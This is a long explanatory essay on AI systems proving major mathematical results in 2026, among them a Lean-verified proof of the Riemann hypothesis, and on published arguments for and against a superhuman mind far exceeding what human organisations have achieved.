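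The proof relies on a smooth outside force that pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not hurry its review. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed the same result with no outside force, but they have not yet released a file of numbers that others need to check their claim.

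Buckmaster has also questioned whether OpenAI drew on drafts he and Alpöge had kept in one of its products. OpenAI said in September that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of the product had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders have no way to check this, as in the dispute over Anthropic's enzymes.

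OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing on about one problem in 11. Many of the manuscripts come with formal proofs that a computer can check.

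The Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the primes stray from their average spacing. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is only 38,263 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for primes below x is never off by more than about (√x ln x)/(8π), which is about 1.1 million at a trillion. Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the points where a certain function equals zero. Computers had confirmed it for trillions of these points, but there are infinitely many. One of the October manuscripts claimed a weaker version.

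On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* says he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". The proof is 17 million lines of code, and he does not yet understand all of it.

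### What a formal proof guarantees

Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against basic rules of logic. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

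The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, on the basis of four checks:

1. **The statement.** Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in number theory had vetted the wording.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same output.
3. **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
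4. **The logic.** Several checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with proofs of their own that they can't accept a false argument, as long as the usual axioms of set theory are sound.

Together these make an error very unlikely. Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most research. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the process was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. A team spent six years formalizing one 255-page paper from the classification of finite simple groups. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model wrote and checked the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof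 in 17 hours. At that speed, machines could plausibly check the whole classification and show whether any gaps remain.

A formal check cannot show whether the statement in the code is the one people care about. If the definition of a smooth force accidentally allowed an infinite one, Lean would accept a trivial proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed. The code can also differ from the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues, who found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

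Results without a formal check need human readers, and there are far too few. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one paper and two others that depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Seventeen faulty papers out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the faults that somebody had noticed.

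### New ideas or old ones combined

Some mathematicians think AI systems mostly combine known ideas, but very persistently. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result by GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the second, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

A larger result also built on old work. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and another of the Clay prizes asks for a proof that the theory makes mathematical sense and has a property called a mass gap. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved the first half. A committee of five physicists accepted the formal proof on 10 November, though they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*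 says the proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans", people would have finished the work by the 1990s.

If Witten is right, the 30-year delay occurred because too few people had the skill and wanted to spend their careers on the work, not because of physics or logic. Houbolt's route to the Moon and the extra ring for LIGO were also available to people who did not pursue them. A company with thousands of agents can assign some to neglected ideas and some to the side of a question that most experts think is wrong.

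The Riemann proof is the best candidate for something new. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect it to contain new ideas, and many very able people had failed to find a proof in 167 years. But nobody understands it well enough yet to say. Alpöge himself expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. The results that people have understood so far are probably the ones closest to familiar work, so judging by them may underrate the machines' originality. The second half of the Yang–Mills problem would be a better test. Witten knows of no earlier work on it that a machine could build on, and he guesses that a solution is far off.

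### Questions that no method can settle

Logic sets hard limits on mathematics that apply to every possible mind that works by following rules. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop:

1. Suppose there were such a program, H.
2. Write another program, D, that runs H on D itself and then does the opposite. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that D will run forever, D stops.
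3. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

Problems like this, which no general method can solve, are called undecidable. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, includes ordinary arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, then some true statements can't be proved from it.

These theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but people can still settle particular cases. In 2024 an online group made up largely of amateurs finished working out which of the simplest computers, those with five internal states, eventually stop, and produced a formal proof. The slowest of those that stop takes 47,176,870 steps. If the usual axioms of mathematics are consistent, they can't settle whether a particular machine with 748 states stops. The axioms become insufficient somewhere between five and 748 states, and nobody knows how close to five that happens.

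### When the only known way is to try everything

Other problems have an answer that a computer could find in principle, but only by an enormous search. One example, called 3-SAT, involves a set of on–off switches and a list of conditions on three switches each, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Two hundred switches have 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible settings.

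Suppose that testing each setting erases one bit, at Landauer's minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The search then takes at least 4.6 × 10³⁹ joules. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so the search would use its entire output for nearly 400,000 years. A reversible computer could avoid most of the erasures but would still have to carry out the steps. If it had carried out a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang, it would have finished fewer than 10³⁶.

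Mathematicians have done far better by finding methods that avoid most of the search. The table ignores smaller factors and still assumes one erasure per trial.

| Method for n switches | Trials when n = 200 | Least energy |
|---|---|---|
| Try everything: 2ⁿ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | The Sun's output for nearly 400,000 years |
| Known by 1985: 1.618ⁿ | 6 × 10⁴¹ | The world's energy use for about three years |
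| Known by 1999: 1.334ⁿ | 10²⁵ | A 10-watt lamp for three-quarters of an hour |
| Known by 2011: 1.308ⁿ | 2 × 10²³ | A 10-watt lamp for a minute |

All of these methods still multiply the work by a fixed factor for every extra switch. About 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every possible method must do this, a claim known as the exponential time hypothesis. Researchers used it in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems were also hard. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that the hypothesis is false, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

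With OpenAI's new method, each added switch multiplies the work by less than any fixed factor above one. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the method is still too slow to settle the larger P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them. Lean has confirmed a slightly weaker version, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that specialists had not yet judged the proof by 7 November. OpenAI warns that practical gains will take much more research, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

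If the refutation stands, researchers mistook a guess about methods for a property of the problem. Some exhaustive searches may still be unavoidable. If each trial reveals only whether that one setting works, even a quantum computer needs about as many trials as the square root of the number of settings, which is 10³⁰ for 200 switches. More speed would help little with that many trials, so a superhuman mind would need to find a pattern in the problem that makes most of them unnecessary, if one exists.

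### Six weeks and ten years

Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis, and volunteers needed a day to check the result. If an unlimited mind had done the thinking instantly, the proof would have taken only the day of checking. The same mind would have saved only 18 months of the ten years or more that the lung drug rentosertib will need to reach patients, if the drug works.

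This is good evidence that thinking was the main obstacle to many open problems in mathematics. The axioms hadn't changed and nobody needed new measurements, yet problems that people had failed to solve for decades were solved within months of better AI models arriving. The comparison doesn't measure how much a better mind would help in medicine, though. AI companies can train a model on mathematics cheaply because a computer can check its proofs, so today's models are probably better mathematicians than biologists. The companies also chose which successes to announce.

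A proof is finished when it is correct, but mathematicians usually also want to know why the theorem is true, so that they can use the proof's ideas elsewhere. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." People will do much of that work, at human speed. The Clay institute will not consider a solution until it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had printed the Riemann proof on the day Alpöge released it, the prize could not be awarded before November 2028, a year or two before rentosertib is likely to reach patients.

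## The arguments about a superhuman mind

Some people infer from the record of human organisations that a superhuman mind could not do much more than they have done. The inference usually starts with four steps:

1. Organised groups achieve far more than any individual.
2. Physical law still limits what those groups can achieve.
3. A superhuman mind would have to obey the same laws.
4. So physical law would limit it too.

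The conclusion is true, and it doesn't need the first two steps, because physical law limits everything. But it doesn't establish where the limits are. By the same reasoning, horses outrun people and physical law limits horses, so physical law must also limit any faster vehicle. That is also true, yet a jet airliner flies more than ten times as fast as a horse can gallop.

Anyone who thinks a superhuman mind would stay close to human achievement must also assume that the best human groups have already achieved most of what is possible. This may be true of some activities but not others. A related assumption is that, even if much more is possible, a superhuman mind might achieve it only a little sooner than people would, because it would have to wait for machines, experiments and institutions. Writers on both sides often switch between these two assumptions without saying so, although evidence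 for one may be irrelevant to the other.

Yudkowsky calls the mistake of leaving out the premise "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova is not infinitely hot, he writes in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

### Intelligence outside the brain

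Yudkowsky was answering François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras. In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet had argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, until machines far surpassed people.

Chollet thinks most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to write, and achieved little. Today, people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances. He argues that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, which will then be one more contributor to civilisation and, like a single person, will be unable to design an intelligence greater than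 its own by itself.

The history of toolkits and pin-making supports much of this, since inherited methods accounted for most of what a trained worker could do. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence, which has not changed much, from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems with tools.

In an interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepted that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but argued that some other part of the system then becomes the bottleneck. His essay gives the example of physics, which he estimates advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.

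### Fishing in a pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a more careful case against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that a claim of such extreme growth needs very strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it, though he does not call the growth physically impossible. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows that much in just under 18 months and reaches infinity soon afterwards. Growth seldom follows a curve like that for long. In 1960, researchers fitted one to the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite by 2026.

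Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Discoveries get harder to make whoever does the research, so artificial researchers would face the same problem.

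How much diminishing returns matter depends on what each fish is worth. Suppose each fish takes 10 per cent longer to catch than the last. An angler who catches 50 in a season would catch about 122 if he worked a thousand times faster. If all the fish are worth the same, his catch would be worth less than two and a half times as much. But if each fish doubles the total value of the catch, as each step of Moore's law doubled the number of transistors on a chip, the 72 extra fish would multiply that value by nearly 5 × 10²¹. Physical limits would stop this growth long before diminishing returns did.

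A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued similarly that returns on research have been diminishing for centuries, and that humanity did best in those same centuries.

Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. This evidence is weaker than it looks because whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a program that gains points steadily improves that ratio exponentially. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, since hardly anyone would call computers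 33 million times more intelligent.

His arguments mostly concern the speed of improvement. Even if they are all correct, slow improvement could still eventually produce a superhuman mind, and that mind could have plenty left to discover.

### When thinking needs hands

Thorstad points out that bottlenecks limit a program much as serial work limits a team. If it can speed up only nine-tenths of a job, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu have built a model of the whole economy on much the same idea. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into physical work, P, and intelligence, I. Physical work needs bodies, machines or somebody's presence. Intelligence covers everything that people or computers can do remotely. Both contribute to output, Y:

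Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of physical work, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, meaning neither is much use without the other. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player with a perfect brain, who would still miss some balls because his arm can move only so fast.

The simplest version has equal weights and ρ = −1, which makes output the harmonic mean of the two inputs, 2PI/(P + I). With one unit of each, output is 1. Increasing thinking to ten units raises output to 1.8, and a thousand units raise it to 1.998, but no amount raises it above 2. Similarly, if a product takes half a day of thinking and half a day of physical work, eliminating the thinking time still leaves half a day of physical work, so output can only double. With nine-tenths of the weight on thinking,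 the ceiling is ten, which is Thorstad's figure.

The ceiling rises quickly if the inputs can replace each other more easily. Economists measure how easily they can do so with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). In the table, the weights are equal and the amount of physical work is fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
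|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

The rows give fairly similar results for ten times as much thinking, but very different results for a thousand times as much. Experience with modest increases is therefore not a very reliable guide to which row describes the economy.

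Kording and Marinescu assume that thinking and physical work are complements. They take their elasticity of substitution from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, which put it between about 0.5 and 0.7. In the equal-weight version of their model, that range caps output at two to five times its starting level. But the study measured how easily machines replace workers, not how easily thinking replaces physical work. Kording calls the latter the key parameter that nobody is measuring.

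They also offer indirect evidence that intelligence brings diminishing returns. Among the top 3 per cent of earners in one study, those who earned more scored slightly lower on tests of ability. A famous study of gifted American children rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. Information technology never added more than one percentage point a year to economic growth. In American surveys from 2024, chatbots saved workers 1.4 per cent of their time on average. All of this fits the model, but the first two findings compare people with each other, the chatbots of 2024 were far weaker than today's, and none of the evidence measures the effect of a thousandfold increase in thinking.

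The model's ceiling also depends on a fixed amount of physical work. A reader of Kording's post objected that poor control software may be the main thing holding robots back, in which case better AI would increase the amount of physical work too. Invention can also change how much physical work a job needs. NASA's choice of lunar-orbit rendezvous saved more rocket fuel than a perfect engine would have saved on the climb to orbit. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into intellectual ones and raise the elasticity. Their ceiling therefore depends on conditions that a mind good at invention would try to change.

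### Tasks that resemble the weather

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. People have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have made them vastly more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they do not expect it to be meaningfully more capable than people who use it.

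They admit that people are slow, and that a chess player with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. But they think that few real tasks depend on speed, and that in many of those that don't, people already make few errors beyond the ones chance makes unavoidable. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that proved extremely good at raising money for charity would not refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give willingly.

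In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that a surprising number of tasks are like weather prediction in that they have inherent limits, which people have more or less reached.

This supplies the missing premise, but it depends on how many tasks resemble weather forecasting rather than chess, and nobody has counted. Even weather forecasting is an imperfect example, because useful forecasts still fall roughly five days short of the estimated limit. Mathematics fits the claim worse. In the same talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great flashes of insight in human science, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. Later that year, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Whether or not the proof contains such an insight, it shows that mathematicians had not reached the limit of what they could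 prove.

The claim about tools also has less to do with limits than it seems. If people with AI can do everything a superhuman AI can do alone, both have the same room to improve on what humans have achieved so far, and the disagreement is about who will be in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence about delays. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but developing them took more than two decades because developers could not let them crash millions of times. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. Their owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the same layout, and the large gains came only when they rearranged the building around the production line. A superhuman mind would face similar delays whenever it needed people to test or adopt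 its ideas. Most of these delays are what Amodei calls constraints from humans, so they could shrink if people chose to move faster.

### How a mind differs from a company

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI and mathematics website Arbital, gives reasons to doubt that the achievements of companies are a fair guide to what a superhuman mind could do. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, because the work divides among many people. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have played Go little better than its strongest player.

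Arbital describes several advantages that an artificial mind could have over a company. It could run on faster hardware, whereas a company is limited by how fast its staff can think. The parts of a single large mind could exchange far more information than people can through speech or writing. Instead of recruiting and training each new worker, as a company must, a program can copy itself with everything it knows, and the copies could share one goal. Companies often behave less sensibly than their cleverest employees would, because executives worry about their own careers and legal liability. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. Arbital suggests that the forecasts would embarrass overconfident managers.

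These weaknesses hurt human groups in several of the eight cases. In Tasmania, some skill was lost each time learners copied an expert. NASA's centres had their own rockets and designs to defend, which helps explain why NASA took 19 months to accept a better route to the Moon. A single mind with one goal would have had less reason to resist that route.

Coordinating copies would take work, however. OpenAI needed a separate program to carry ideas between groups of agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem. In the discussion under the LessWrong post on organisations, one commenter argued that every extra computer in a network adds overhead, so returns must diminish. Another replied that well-designed networks can keep the overhead so low that they would run out of room on Earth before they became too slow. Such networks work for jobs that split into independent parts, such as searching a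 database, but they would help much less with analysing a chess position, where every piece can affect every other.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate the possible speed advantage in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor can switch a billion times a second, and they assume a neuron can fire at most 100 times a second. If doing the work of one firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence, a machine could think 1,000,000,000/(1,000 × 100), or 10,000, times faster than a person. They offer this as a rough indication of what physics permits and do not claim that anyone knows how to build such a machine.

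Energy would not rule out a copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times faster. A rough estimate is that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the copy would need 10¹⁹. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so it would use about a megawatt, well within the capacity of a large data centre. The larger difficulty is that thinking faster would not speed up anything outside the machine. During the 52 weeks that each patient spends in the rentosertib trial, this mind would have the equivalent of 10,000 years to think about the drug. It would still have to wait for the trial results to learn whether its conclusions from existing data were wrong.

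### Why the argument does not rule out humans

Yudkowsky replies to Chollet mainly by applying Chollet's argument to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, their upbringing and the other animals around them, and even the cleverest chimpanzee has no great power over its circumstances. By Chollet's reasoning, no ape could have walked on the Moon, but humans are apes and have done so. Anyone who argues that superhuman minds are impossible should therefore explain why the same argument doesn't rule out humans.

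He also denies that clever people show what greater intelligence could do, because all humans have nearly the same brain design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have them all. Evolution could hardly favour genes that were so rarely useful, so complicated abilities end up either in nearly everyone or in no one. Einstein's brain was at most a slightly better version of the usual design, so his life is little evidence about a mind 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster.

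Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. According to the theorem, no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answers with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next toss from those already seen:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2)

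After four heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next toss will be heads. If every possible sequence of tosses were equally common, the rule would be useless, because heads and tails would be equally likely even after a thousand heads. But the real world contains patterns, so a method that looks for them does better than guessing. Some methods find more patterns than others. If heads and tails alternate for 16 tosses, Laplace's rule still gives 50 per cent, while a person sees the pattern and predicts the next toss. A mind that recognised more kinds of pattern than people do would be more general than people in the same way that people are more general than Laplace's rule.

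This answers the argument from the theorem, but the comparison with chimpanzees is less decisive. Chimpanzees pass on only simple skills and do not accumulate knowledge over many generations as people do. If cumulative culture explains most of the gap between the two species, the gap opened because humans crossed a threshold, and there may be no second threshold for a machine to cross. Yudkowsky's other favourite example, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed centuries of human play in three days, but it could practise on a perfect simulation of Go. A mind studying medicine would have no such simulation of its subject.

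The two men disagree less about the pace of research than the titles of their pieces suggest. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has advanced at a steady rate in recent decades, but he blames human bureaucracies and would not expect the same problem in a single mind. He also expects bottlenecks. If researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but their computers did not, he thinks AI research might go only 50 times faster, which would still fit a century of progress into two years.

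### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

A superhuman mind would have the most room to surprise people in what some AI researchers call a rich domain, a field such as medicine, business or politics that has too many options for people to search and no known rule that limits what anyone could achieve. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because people can play it perfectly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Chess has far too many positions for people to search, but its rules guarantee that nobody can do better than perfect play.

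Arbital illustrates the possible gap between human and superhuman minds with the problem of cooling a house on a hot day. Someone in the eleventh century might think of running cold river water over the surfaces near the rooms. The same person would not recognise even an exact plan of an air conditioner as a solution, because nobody then knew how pressure and temperature are related. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot, lets it release that heat outdoors, and then lets it expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room.

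Yudkowsky tells the same story about the year 1517 and expects a superhuman mind to have strategies that would look just as pointless to people now. The three-kilometre ring in one machine-made detector design was puzzling in a similar way, on a smaller scale, but Adhikari's team needed only months to explain it.

The air conditioner example also supports the other side. People in the eleventh century had the same kind of brain as people today, so the whole gap came from knowledge and tools, as Chollet and Narayanan would expect. The example shows that a society can have a lot of room to advance without suspecting it, but not that advancing takes a better brain.

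### Not yet found, or beyond anyone's grasp

A child today can learn in an afternoon how an air conditioner works. Nobody in the eleventh century had thought of the idea, but humans were capable of understanding it. Whether any ideas are beyond human understanding is a separate question.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. One of his reasons is that any ordinary computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can follow the same instructions. An artificial mind might have more speed and memory, but people can use machines to add to their own. Deutsch thinks that believing some explanations are permanently closed to people means believing that the world does not ultimately make sense, and he compares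 this to believing in the supernatural.

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In a 1989 paper on consciousness, he argued that every kind of mind can form some concepts and not others. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and he saw no reason why humans should be the first species without such gaps. The linguist Noam Chomsky uses the example of a maze in which the right path turns at every prime-numbered junction. A rat will never learn the maze because it lacks the concept of a prime.

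Deutsch could answer that rats do not explain anything, even slowly, so their failure is not evidence about creatures that do. But his argument from computing also has a gap, because a person can follow instructions without understanding them. Someone who worked through a superhuman mind's calculations by hand might get the right answer without knowing why it was right. At one step a second, they would need about 30 million years to reproduce what a brain does in one second.

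An example from logic partly supports Deutsch. Given a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, one can construct the sentence "This sentence has no proof from these axioms shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had a shorter proof, it would be false and the axioms could easily refute it, but consistent axioms can't prove a sentence they also refute. So the sentence is true. The axioms do prove it, by ruling out every shorter proof one at a time, but no proof from them could fit in the observable universe. Yet a short argument from outside the system explains why the sentence is true. People can therefore sometimes understand a result even when they could never read its proof, though some important truths may have no such short argument.

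The evidence so far cannot settle whether some of a machine's ideas are beyond human understanding. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas after brief study but failed on more than half of the later puzzles. Mathematicians have only begun to read the 17-million-line Riemann proof. Someone can show that an idea is within human reach by explaining it, but failing to understand it, for however long, doesn't prove that it is out of reach, because people may just need more time. In the meantime, anyone who has to act on a machine's advice can't tell an idea that humans can never understand from one they haven't understood yet.

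### Surprises and prohibitions

A run of surprising discoveries can end. This weakens an argument often made by people who expect enormous gains, that the next discoveries will be just as important as past ones because every past century would have astonished the one before. Between 1492 and 1820, European explorers kept finding lands that were new to them, including North and South America, Australia and Antarctica. There are none left to find, because satellites have mapped the Earth's whole surface. Fundamental physics may be partly like this. Unlike anyone in the eleventh century, physicists now have well-tested equations for ordinary matter at everyday temperatures, and any new theory will have to agree with them wherever experiments have confirmed them.

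Established laws rule some things out for any mind. No mind can turn lead into gold by mixing chemicals, because chemical reactions rearrange electrons but do not change the nucleus, which is what makes an atom lead. No mind can send a signal faster than light. These laws also apply to designs that nobody has thought of, so the limits of human imagination are no reason to doubt them.

However, we can know the laws of physics without knowing everything they allow. For a century, physicists have known the equations that govern the atoms in a drug, but nobody can use them to work out which molecule would cure lung scarring. Most future surprises may be unexpected uses of familiar physics, as the air conditioner would be to a nineteenth-century physicist who understood gases.

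Even a limit that seems firm can turn out to be conditional. Suppose a room is at 25 degrees and the air outside is at 35. The law that limits heat pumps then allows an air conditioner to remove at most about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity. An engineer could apply that limit to a machine from the year 3000 without knowing how it worked. But the calculation assumes that the heat goes into the warm air outside. In 2014 engineers at Stanford University showed that a specially coated panel on a roof can stay cooler than the surrounding air in direct sunlight without electricity. The panel radiates heat through the atmosphere into space, which is far colder than the air.
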